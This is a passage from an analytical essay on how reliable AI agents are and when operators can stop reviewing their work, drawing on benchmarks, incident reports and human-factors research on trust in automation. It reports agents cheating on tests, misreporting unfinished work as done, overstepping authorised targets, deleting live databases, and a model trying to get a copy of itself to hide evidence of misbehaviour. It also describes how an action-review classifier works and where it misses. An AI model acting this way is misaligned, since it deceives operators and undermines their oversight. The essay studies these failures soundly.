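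Longer test tasks would not solve every measurement problem, because models can also cheat by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. When METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found that the model cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same basic setup. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. If METR counts cheating as failure, as it normally does, the horizon is about 11 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. If it discards those runs, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and if it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust.

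An operator has good reason to count cheating as failure. If the shop's agent makes a test pass without fixing the order page, customers still can't order, and the shop may take longer to find out than if the agent had given up. How often agents cheat in real work is harder to judge, because METR thinks the wording of its instructions affects the rate.

### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

A time horizon shows how long a task can be before an agent fails too often. It doesn't tell the shop whether the agent will do the same thing tomorrow, cope with a reworded request or recognise a repair that has gone wrong. Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and other hazardous technology, and found four concerns that kept recurring: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They turned these into twelve metrics, each with a score from 0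 to 1:

| Dimension | Metric | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | The agent uses the same kinds of action each time |
| Consistency | Order of actions | It takes them in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Time, cost and number of calls vary little |
| Robustness | Faults | Success holds up when tools time out or return errors |
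| Robustness | Environment | It holds up when data formats or field names change |
| Robustness | Prompts | It holds up when the instruction has different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | The agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Its confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Confidence is close to 1 for successes and 0 for failures |
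| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | The broken rules do little damage |

The robustness scores are ratios of success rates. If an agent normally succeeds at 80% of tasks, but at only 72% when the researchers make some of its tools fail, its score for robustness to faults is 0.9.

The predictability scores are based on how confident the agent says it is when researchers ask after each task. An agent can be well calibrated without helping anyone find its failures. Suppose the shop's erratic agent, which fails at a random tenth of repairs, says after every repair that it is 90% confident. Its calibration is perfect, but the developer learns nothing about which repairs to review. Its Brier score would still be 0.91, and Rabanser and colleagues use only the Brier score to represent predictability in their overall rating. An operator with time to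 check only a tenth of an agent's work should look at discrimination instead.

To measure safety, an AI judge reads the record of each run, lists the rules the agent broke and rates the severity of the worst violation as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that does something disastrous in 1%. Because averages can hide rare disasters, the researchers leave safety out of the overall rating and treat any decline in it as a separate problem. They also don't test what happens when someone attacks or tricks the agent.

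### Has reliability improved?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the newest. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that require web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds.

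Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers set the sampling temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero wherever that setting was adjustable. They then tried five rewordings of each instruction, changed the format of the data, and separately gave the agent's tools a 20% chance of failing.

Over two years of releases, success rates rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, though they can't rule out other explanations.

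Some dimensions did improve. Newer models, especially Claude models, were much better calibrated and broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. Most of the remaining violations were low or moderate in severity, and the most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Most models also handled failing tools and changed data formats well. They had more trouble with reworded instructions, which is surprising because a broken tool is a real obstacle, while "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" mean the same thing. The newest models were also modestly better at handling rewording.

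Consistency was the weak point. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the time and money they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways to attempt a task, which makes their attempts differ more. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones. A developer who reviewed only the repairs that an agent felt unsure about would therefore risk missing faulty ones, particularly on open-ended work.

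Poor consistency scores are compatible with the continued growth of METR's 80% horizon, because the horizon grows when success rates do, and Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of success rates. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the other half, and its successor has a 90% chance of success on every task. The failure rate falls from 50% to 10%, but outcome consistency also falls, from 1 to 0.64. Most operators would still prefer the successor, unless they could tell in advance which tasks the first agent would fail.

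Consistency is also not fully independent of success rate. An agent with an average success rate of 95% can't score below 0.81 for outcome consistency, because it fails too rarely to be very inconsistent. If success rates keep rising, agents will eventually look consistent on these tests even if no one works on consistency.

Limited testing is a further reason for caution. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's tasks, so one more success changes a model's success rate by nearly four percentage points. They also tested each set of tasks with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. Other scaffolds might produce different results.

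### Grading agents like employees

METR's tasks are less messy than most paid work. They have clear instructions and a result that a program can check, and they rarely depend on other people. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and graders held the output to the standard they expect of human employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. The best models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

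Hong and colleagues count a 65% score as a failed task, since Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from a person. The faults could be serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, but it produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment.

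*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a poor sign for operators who hope to have an agent review its own work.

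An average of 82% does not mean that Epoch could hand over 82% of the work. If a task had ten requirements and an agent had an 82% chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all ten in about one attempt in seven. The actual models never met the whole standard, probably because the requirements they missed were the hard ones in each task. Hong and colleagues say the October scores may also reflect success on the easier items, since models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

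The study's main weakness is that it covers one organisation, whose staff wrote the standard and did the grading. Epoch also dropped chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time. The remaining tasks are therefore, to some extent, the ones agents still fail, which makes the lack of successes less surprising. But Epoch now partly automates its chart-making, which is a small, clear case of an operator waiting until an agent was good enough before delegating a task, and then delegating only part of it.

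### What an average score can hide

An agent that can't find a file it needs can stop and tell the operator, who can then supply it, or it can carry on without the file and not mention it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave such obstacles unreported in two of the company's tests. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

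Suppose the web shop's agent can't find the script that places a dummy order, so it skips the test and reports that the repair is finished. If the repair is right, the run still counts as a success in the agent's success rate. But the developer believes that the repair passed a test that never ran, and has no reason to look further. If the repair is wrong, customers will discover it. An operator that reviews only the agent's final report will miss this kind of failure, so the operator has to check separately whether the tests ran.

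Despite GPT-6.2's impressive benchmark results, early users complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops and marked tasks as finished too soon (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI believes that some of them missed last-minute improvements, but acknowledges room for more. Complaints from launch week can't show how common these problems are.

An agent can also do harm that nobody asked for. When it announced GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when given a difficult or impossible task. The company designed the test in response to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when run without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

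The test deliberately put the model in a difficult position, so that figure doesn't measure how often it would overstep in ordinary use. It does suggest that harm is more likely when an agent can't do what the operator wants. The PocketOS deletion also began when an agent got stuck. An agent with broad permissions may be more dangerous when its task is impossible than when it is hard. Operators who think only about whether a task will succeed may miss this risk because they assume that the worst outcome is an unfinished task.

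Some of this behaviour may also be difficult to detect. During the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI shared incidents with METR, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and disclosed these incidents, but said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

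### Are the tests at fault, and have newer models caught up?

Some of the failures in these studies were caused by errors in the tests. In τ-bench, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks had problems such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. On the clean set, success rates were significantly higher for all the models, and predictability and safety were better for almost all of them. The gain in predictability makes sense, because a faulty answer key makes an agent look overconfident when its confidence was justified.

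However, consistency and robustness did not reliably improve on the clean tasks. A wrong answer key can cause a success to be graded as a failure, but it can't easily explain why an agent gets the same task right on one run and wrong on another. The finding that reliability has stalled is also strongest on GAIA, which this comparison did not cover.

Poor tooling is a less convincing explanation for failures in these tests, because most models coped well when the researchers deliberately broke their tools. Tooling probably matters more elsewhere. If added instructions in Codex can make a model report obstacles it would otherwise omit, an agent's reliability depends partly on the software around the model, which an operator may be able to improve without waiting for a better model.

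The argument that newer models have closed the gap has better support. In OpenAI's test of overstepping, GPT-6 Astra went beyond the authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher on Epoch's tasks than Fable 5.1 had a few weeks earlier, although the two rounds may not be strictly comparable. Rabanser and colleagues tested only older models, so their conclusions may already be out of date for the best agents.

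But OpenAI wrote its test after an incident it already knew about, and a model that no longer makes a known mistake may still make others. A count of zero is also weaker evidence when it comes from fewer trials. New versions don't improve in every respect, either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, the same as GPT-6 Astra in the earlier round. In OpenAI's tests, it took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces but was more likely to leave obstacles out of its reports. An operator that switched to the new model might be able to relax some limits on what the agent can access, but it would have to check the agent's reports more carefully.

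## When is an agent reliable enough to run without a person checking it?

An operator can sensibly stop checking an agent's work long before the agent is perfect. The failures that checking would prevent only have to cost less than the checking does. The web shop could work out where that point lies from four numbers:

- *q*, the agent's success rate at a repair
- *L*, the loss from a failure that nobody catches in time
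- *c*, the cost of reviewing one repair, including the delay while it waits for approval
- *d*, the share of failures that review catches

Without review, failures cost the shop (1 − *q*)*L* per repair on average. With review, the shop pays *c* every time and still suffers the failures that the developer misses, so the average cost is *c* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)*L*. Running without review is therefore cheaper when

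*c* > (1 − *q*)*dL*

The reliability threshold is the success rate at which both options cost the same:

*q*\* = 1 − *c* / (*dL*)

Suppose a review costs $50 and catches 80% of failures. If an uncaught failure costs the shop $1,000 in lost orders, the agent can skip review at a success rate of 1 − 50/800, or 93.75%, which means the shop can tolerate one failure in 16 repairs. If an uncaught failure destroys customers' records and costs $1 million, the shop can tolerate only about one in 16,000.

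The formula assumes that fixing a failure costs nothing once review has caught it. In practice, someone has to redo the work. If that costs $400, catching a $1,000 failure saves only $600, and the threshold drops to about 90%. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which nearly 30% of senior developers and 17% of junior developers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time they had saved.

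The loss *L* also has to be an average over all failures, including rare disasters. Suppose 99 failures in 100 cost $100 and the other one costs $1 million. The average is about $10,100, which puts the threshold at 99.4%. An operator that has seen only the $100 failures would put it at 37.5%. A small company that could not survive a $1 million loss should set the threshold even higher, because it might not stay in business long enough for its losses to average out.

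The value of *d* also depends on how carefully the reviewer works. Nolan reports a case from the code-review company CodeRabbit in which an AI assistant wrote code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but would have crashed the company's live database. If the shop's developer skims each repair and catches only 20% of failures, the threshold for a $1,000 loss falls from 93.75% to 75%. The agent is no safer, but above 75% reliability such a careless review prevents less than $50 in expected losses, so the shop does better to skip it.

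### Delegating more without a better agent

An operator can change *L*, *c* and *d* much faster than it can get a more reliable agent. The simplest way to reduce *L* is to make actions reversible. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database sent its request through the API of the hosting company Railway, which carried it out immediately. Railway's website would have delayed the deletion for 48 hours, giving the customer time to cancel it. Railway now applies the same delay to deletions through the API and also delays deleting backups, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

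If a delay like this turned the web shop's $1 million loss into a $1,000 outage, the shop could tolerate one failure in 16 repairs instead of one in 16,000 with the same agent. But the delay only helps if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours, and it can't undo the leak of a password. Even when data is recovered, the outage can be long. PocketOS got its data back, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware, but its outage lasted 30 hours according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

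A spending limit works in a similar way. If the shop lets an agent order stock with a payment card limited to $500, and an order can't do any other damage, the threshold is at most 87.5%. The limit has to cover the agent's total spending as well as each order, because an agent that misreads a supplier's price list once will probably misread it every time.

Operators can also remove the dangerous command from the tool. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, says that version 8 of the database software Prisma has no reset command and no longer uses a scratch database. In the July accident that Antipov reported, the agent wiped a live database by naming it as the scratch database.

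Automatic checks that take little compute reduce *c*. One example is the classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions, for which Anthropic has published error rates. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing them inside the project skip the classifier, since reading changes nothing and a developer can undo the edits. Most other actions go through a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reviews it again and reasons before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something dangerous.

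On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the full system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped what the user wanted, so *d* is about 0.83. With so few examples, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The examples came from sessions in which someone refused the action or flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overstepping that nobody noticed.

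Suppose such a check costs the shop ten cents per repair. If a failure costs $1,000, the check is worth running as long as the agent fails at least once in 8,300 repairs. The check also makes human review less valuable, because only 17% of failures now reach the developer. If a failure costs $1 million, the shop can skip the developer's review once the agent fails less than about once in 2,700 repairs, compared with once in 16,000 without the check.

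The ten-cent figure may be too low for some agents. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent itself. Anthropic says that its classifier should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

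### How many clean runs are enough?

To use the threshold, an operator has to know the agent's success rate, and estimating it takes many runs when failures are rare. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, independently, its chance of completing *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 3/*n*, that chance is about 5%. An operator that has seen *n* runs without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

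For the web shop, with 1,000 repairs a year, a $50 review and *d* = 0.8, the rule gives these requirements:

| Loss from an uncaught failure | Tolerable failure rate | Clean runs needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 16 | 48 | 2.5 weeks |
| $10,000 | 1 in 160 | 480 | 6 months |
| $100,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 4,800 | 5 years |
| $1 million | 1 in 16,000 | 48,000 | 48 years |

If the agent fails once, the last requirement rises from 48,000 runs to about 76,000. The agent also has to be much more reliable than the threshold to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails on average once in 16,000 runs has only a 5% chance of completing 48,000 without a failure, while one that is ten times more reliable has about a 74% chance.

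Some of the runs counted as successful may also have failed unnoticed. If the developer catches only 80% of failures and the rest are never discovered, the shop needs 60,000 runs with no failure found.

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with the software in aircraft and power stations. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that if software has run for some period without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has a 50:50 chance of running for the same period again without failing. By the same reasoning, a shop whose agent has made 1,000 repairs without a failure has even odds of getting through the next 1,000 without one. For a 99% chance, the agent would first need to make 99,000 repairs without a failure.

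A strong belief beforehand that the software is reliable would reduce the testing needed, but the confidence would then come mostly from that belief. Littlewood and Strigini point out that if a buyer wants software that typically runs for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand, the buyer must already believe before testing that it will run that long.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test flight-control software against a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy would have to run for more than a million years before even one failure was likely. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

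AI agents doing office work don't need to be that reliable. If a repair takes an hour, one failure in 16,000 falls within the range that Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability. They found that testing becomes feasible when a system makes few decisions and testers can run through them quickly. The shop could run thousands of copies of its agent on copies of its database and complete 48,000 practice repairs in days.

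However, a person or an automatic test then has to judge whether each practice repair is right, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than running the software. If the shop had an automatic test good enough to judge 48,000 practice repairs, it could also run that test on every live repair, and it would no longer need such a reliable agent.

The shop's threshold for a $1 million failure is stricter than the limit in British nuclear regulators' 1991 draft guidance, which Littlewood and Strigini cite. That guidance allowed nobody to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 times it was needed. Nuclear engineers dealt with this limit by adding separate safety systems so that a software failure would not be a disaster, much as an operator does by adding undo and independent backups.

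Operators can't safely assume that adding checks will eliminate failures, because the checks may miss the same ones. Two checks that each miss 17% of failures would together miss only 3% if they were independent. But Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job, and the programs failed together more often than they would have by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. AI models that check other AI models may well share weaknesses in the same way, particularly if they come from the same company.

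### Why a good record goes out of date

An agent's record of clean runs is evidence about the version that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini warned that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a worse one, and they saw no way to regain confidence except by running the changed software for a long time. Replacing an agent's model is a much bigger change than fixing a fault, and the new version can be worse in some respects, as GPT-6.2 Astra was.

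If the shop's agent gets a new model every three months, the shop sees only about 250 repairs by each version. Even if all of them succeed, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the failure rate. At the shop's costs, that bound justifies dropping review only where a failure would cost less than about $5,200. Where a failure would cost more, the model is replaced before the shop has enough evidence to drop review.

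If the shop's last four versions were all reliable enough, that is some evidence that the next one will be too. Littlewood and Strigini considered this sort of argument for software produced by a method with a good record. If all *n* products so far have met the standard, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next will meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After four good versions, that is 83%, which is still far from one failure in 16,000.

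The record also depends on the conditions the agent worked in. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody could use tests in one setting to predict reliability in another. A new table in the shop's database or a sale that brings ten times the usual orders could make old results a poor predictor of how the agent will perform. Even a new laptop can affect reliability, as one of the accidents below shows.

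A long run of successes on honest inputs is almost no evidence of how an agent will handle hostile ones. Reliability estimates based on past runs assume that inputs turn up by chance, but attackers choose theirs. If an agent mishandles one customer message in a million, a shop may never see it happen unless an attacker discovers that message and sends it every day. Attackers can also hide instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read, which is why Claude Code scans such material before the agent reads it.

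Measuring reliability can still be useful, even though all of this makes very high reliability hard to demonstrate. Writing for the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can usefully quantify software reliability in at least some cases. The web shop could do so for its $1,000 failures, where 48 repairs are enough.

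### What operators changed after accidents

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he describes how Claude Code destroyed the site's live database. The site used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a file listing what exists. Grigorev had just moved to a new laptop and the file was still on the old one, so Terraform behaved as if nothing existed and started creating about a hundred items instead of the five or six he expected.

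Grigorev had switched off permission checks, so the agent had started work before it was clear what had gone wrong. Grigorev stopped it and told it to delete only the new items. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the missing file from the old laptop, and the agent unpacked it into the folder it was working in. Terraform's list now described the live site. When the agent proposed deleting everything on the list in one go, Grigorev agreed, believing the list still contained only the new items.

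The database was deleted, and so were its automatic backups, because Amazon's cloud service deletes those along with the database. Amazon had kept a hidden copy, and restoring it took about a day. A person reviewed the action that deleted the database, but approved it without knowing that the file had changed.

Afterwards, Grigorev turned on two kinds of protection against deletion, gave the new project its own Terraform setup, and began copying the database every night to storage that neither Terraform nor the database controls. Grigorev decided against separate cloud accounts for testing and live work, and against a formal approval process, judging them too much trouble for one person. Grigorev kept using agents because they save so much time. In the model, these changes mostly reduce *L*, while the rejected approval process would have increased *c*.

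The cause of a December 2025 outage at Amazon is disputed. A service that shows cloud customers their spending failed in one region. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* cites a Financial Times report that the problem lasted 13 hours and began when Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and says any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the outage. It nevertheless made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

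Amazon's shopping site then had several outages in March 2026, and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that one blocked checkout for six hours. Nolan reports that an internal document listed changes made with AI's help as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference to AI was gone before the meeting about them. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools and that faulty AI-written code caused none of them. According to NDTV, the company announced a 90-day reset during which changes to 335 critical systems needed documentation and two reviews.

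Amazon chose more review, while Grigorev chose better backups. The threshold model would predict this difference, since an outage at Amazon can affect millions of customers, which easily justifies the cost of a second reviewer. But Amazon's new rules also appear to cover changes made by people, so they are evidence of how a company responds to outages in general and only weak evidence of how it responds to unreliable agents.

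### Do users behave as the model predicts?

If users follow the threshold model, they should give agents more freedom as success rates rise and as they gather their own evidence. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy shows both patterns. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

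Experienced users let the agent run without any manual approval about twice as often as beginners did, and the rule of three may explain why. Someone who has had 50 sessions without a failure can rule out a failure rate above 6%. At the web shop's costs, that justifies dropping review only where a failure would cost less than about $1,000. After 750 sessions without a failure, that limit rises to about $15,600. Few users can have had 750 sessions without a failure, but those with more experience have better grounds for judging what an agent can handle. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than beginners did, so they had not stopped watching it.

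Users should also give agents more freedom where failures do little harm. Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and few groups scored high on both. Routine checks of whether systems were running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while deploying fixes to live web applications scored 4.8 and 3.6. About 80% of actions came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

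Only 0.8% of the actions, or one in 125, appeared irreversible. If the web shop's commands were similar, and the shop could recognise the irreversible ones beforehand, a developer who reviewed only those would step in about once every three repairs instead of forty times per repair. Such selective review may explain how users can give agents so much freedom without constant disasters.

People were involved in a smaller share of the actions on complex tasks than on simple ones, even though agents fail at complex tasks more often, which should make review more valuable. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. That can be consistent with the model, because the work of reviewing rises in proportion to the number of steps, while the chance of failure can't rise above 100%. If each step has a 1% chance of ruining the task, a 100-step task takes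 ten times as much work to review as a 10-step task but is less than seven times as likely to fail. Complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users, who approve fewer steps individually.

The timing of the changes fits less well. The longest stretches for which people let Claude Code run nearly doubled between October and January, but they grew smoothly instead of jumping when Anthropic released a better model. Users may take time to learn what a new model can do. But the growth would also be smooth if users were getting used to the tool or becoming more ambitious, regardless of how often it failed.

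Reviewers also seem to become careless, which the model doesn't account for. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high rate isn't alarming in itself, but the company says that people stop paying close attention after so many approvals. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that some people had stopped reviewing code altogether. Engadget reported that Amazon's management had set a target for 80% of its engineers to use Kiro every week. Such a target rewards using the agent whether or not it has met anyone's threshold for reliability.

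Users' behaviour moves mostly in the directions the model predicts, but there is no good evidence that they stop checking agents at the right point. Nobody has published the losses from failure and the effort of review for the users whose delegation Anthropic measured. In Grigorev's case, the estimate of *L* was wrong. Grigorev stayed calm when the database vanished, because a backup ran every night and the loss should have been a short interruption. Knowing the agent's exact success rate would not have corrected that estimate.

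Operators may also count only the losses they bear themselves. If a failure at the web shop cost its customers $999,000 and the shop $1,000, the shop would save money by dropping review once the agent's success rate reached 93.75%. If it gave its customers' losses the same weight as its own, it would keep review until the failure rate fell to one in 16,000. PocketOS's customers had no say in what the company's agent was allowed to delete.

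## When do people trust automation too much or too little?

The web shop can apply a reliability threshold only if it knows how often its agent fails. In practice, the developer has a rough impression of how good the agent is and how well they would do the repair themselves. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have found that people tend to use automation when they trust it more than their own ability, and to take manual control when they don't. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) credits this finding to experiments published by Lee and Moray in 1994 and by de Vries and colleagues in 2003.

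A developer who overrates their own skill may reject an agent that would do better, and one who lacks confidence may rely on an agent that does worse. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "disuse" for rejecting automation that would help and "misuse" for relying on automation too much.

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted its autopilot so much that they failed to take over even as it crashed the plane. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

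Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. They also ask how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability, which they call resolution, and whether it applies to particular functions or to the machine as a whole. Resolution is a serious problem for anyone delegating to an agent. The shop can tolerate one failure in 16 repairs if a failure costs $1,000, but only one in 16,000 if it costs $1 million. Agents at both levels would seem to work nearly every time to a developer who has watched a few dozen repairs.

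### How trust rises and falls

In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, which Yang and colleagues describe, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual. After ten practice trials they did 50 more, and a pump failed on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault. Manzey and colleagues saw a similar drop in 2012, when their automation failed once or twice among 20 successes.

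Failures were rare in both experiments, so each may simply have come as a shock. Yang and colleagues made them common. They showed 75 people a long series of pictures and then, in 40 trials, asked which of two pictures each person had seen before. Participants answered, received a recommendation from an automated aid and gave a final answer. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. After learning whether their final answer was right, participants rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The average changes in trust were:

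| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Bad advice lowered trust about three times as much as good advice raised it. The difference was fairly large, at 0.62 standard deviations when the participant's own answers were right both times and 0.66 when they were wrong both times.

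Yang and colleagues call this a negativity bias, but much of it may be sensible. Someone who believes an aid is right 75% of the time should find a failure three times as surprising as a success, so by the standard rules of probability, the failure should shift their belief three times as far. The comparison is rough because a trust rating isn't quite an estimate of probability.

The final outcome also affected participants' trust, to a degree that is harder to defend. When participants had first answered correctly and the aid then gave bad advice, their trust in it fell by 5.0 points if they followed the advice and 3.7 if they ignored it (a difference of 0.36 standard deviations), although the aid had made the same mistake. A developer who judges an agent this way will be too forgiving of near misses. If the shop's agent sends a delete command to the wrong table and the table happens to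 be empty, the mistake is as much a warning as if the table had held orders.

Good advice raised trust more when participants had first got the answer wrong themselves. This suggests that an agent's good work will raise trust most among people who couldn't have done it themselves, and they are often the least able to check it.

On these averages, one failure cancels about three successes, so trust should grow if a machine succeeds more than about 75% of the time. At the end of the experiment, average trust was 57 in the 70% group, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group. People had therefore noticed the differences in reliability, although some of their reactions were unreasonable. But trust would also grow in an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, even though it is far too unreliable to work without review on a job where a failure costs $1 million.

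An automated system's first failure may damage trust the most. Hobbs and colleagues write that people often start by assuming automation is perfect, so they trust it too much at first and quickly lose that trust after any error. Familiarity affects trust as well as performance. They also cite research on aircraft automation in which operators viewed a system very favourably when its behaviour was familiar and matched their training and the way they worked by hand. That can be reasonable, because familiar failings are easier to work around, but familiarity can also mislead. An agent that ends every job with the same tidy report will look dependable whether or not the repairs work.

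### Delegating to a language model

Biswas and colleagues' experiment with a simulated AI, published in April 2026, tested the same ideas on the kinds of tasks people now give to language models. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar checking, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. Participants did ten trials of each task and saw the correct answer after each trial.

The results fit the old rule about trust and self-confidence fairly well. A ten-point increase in belief in the AI's accuracy raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, while a ten-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. Before the first trial, however, self-confidence made no clear difference.

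Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy depended partly on things other than its performance. Before they had seen any answers, their estimates of its accuracy were about eight points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. Participants who knew more about AI also started out more optimistic. The expectations participants carried from one task to the next reflected their impressions of the AI, and its actual accuracy had no detectable effect beyond those impressions.

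Revising beliefs by only half as much as they should, as participants did, can have large effects on people's trust. Suppose a developer is 80% sure that an agent will succeed at a task, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from ten earlier trials. After seeing the agent succeed three times in ten, the developer should be about 55% sure, but revising by half as much would leave them at about 67%. If they started at 40% and saw nine successes in ten, they should reach 65% but would reach only about 52%. Revising too little can therefore cause both misuse of a bad agent and disuse of a good one. Trust can still fall sharply after a failure, since people can react more strongly to failures than to successes and still react too little to both.

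The stakes were low, and each decision covered a single answer whose result participants saw immediately. An operator who hands an agent a whole day's work may not find out for weeks that some of it was wrong, and would probably judge the agent less accurately than these participants did.

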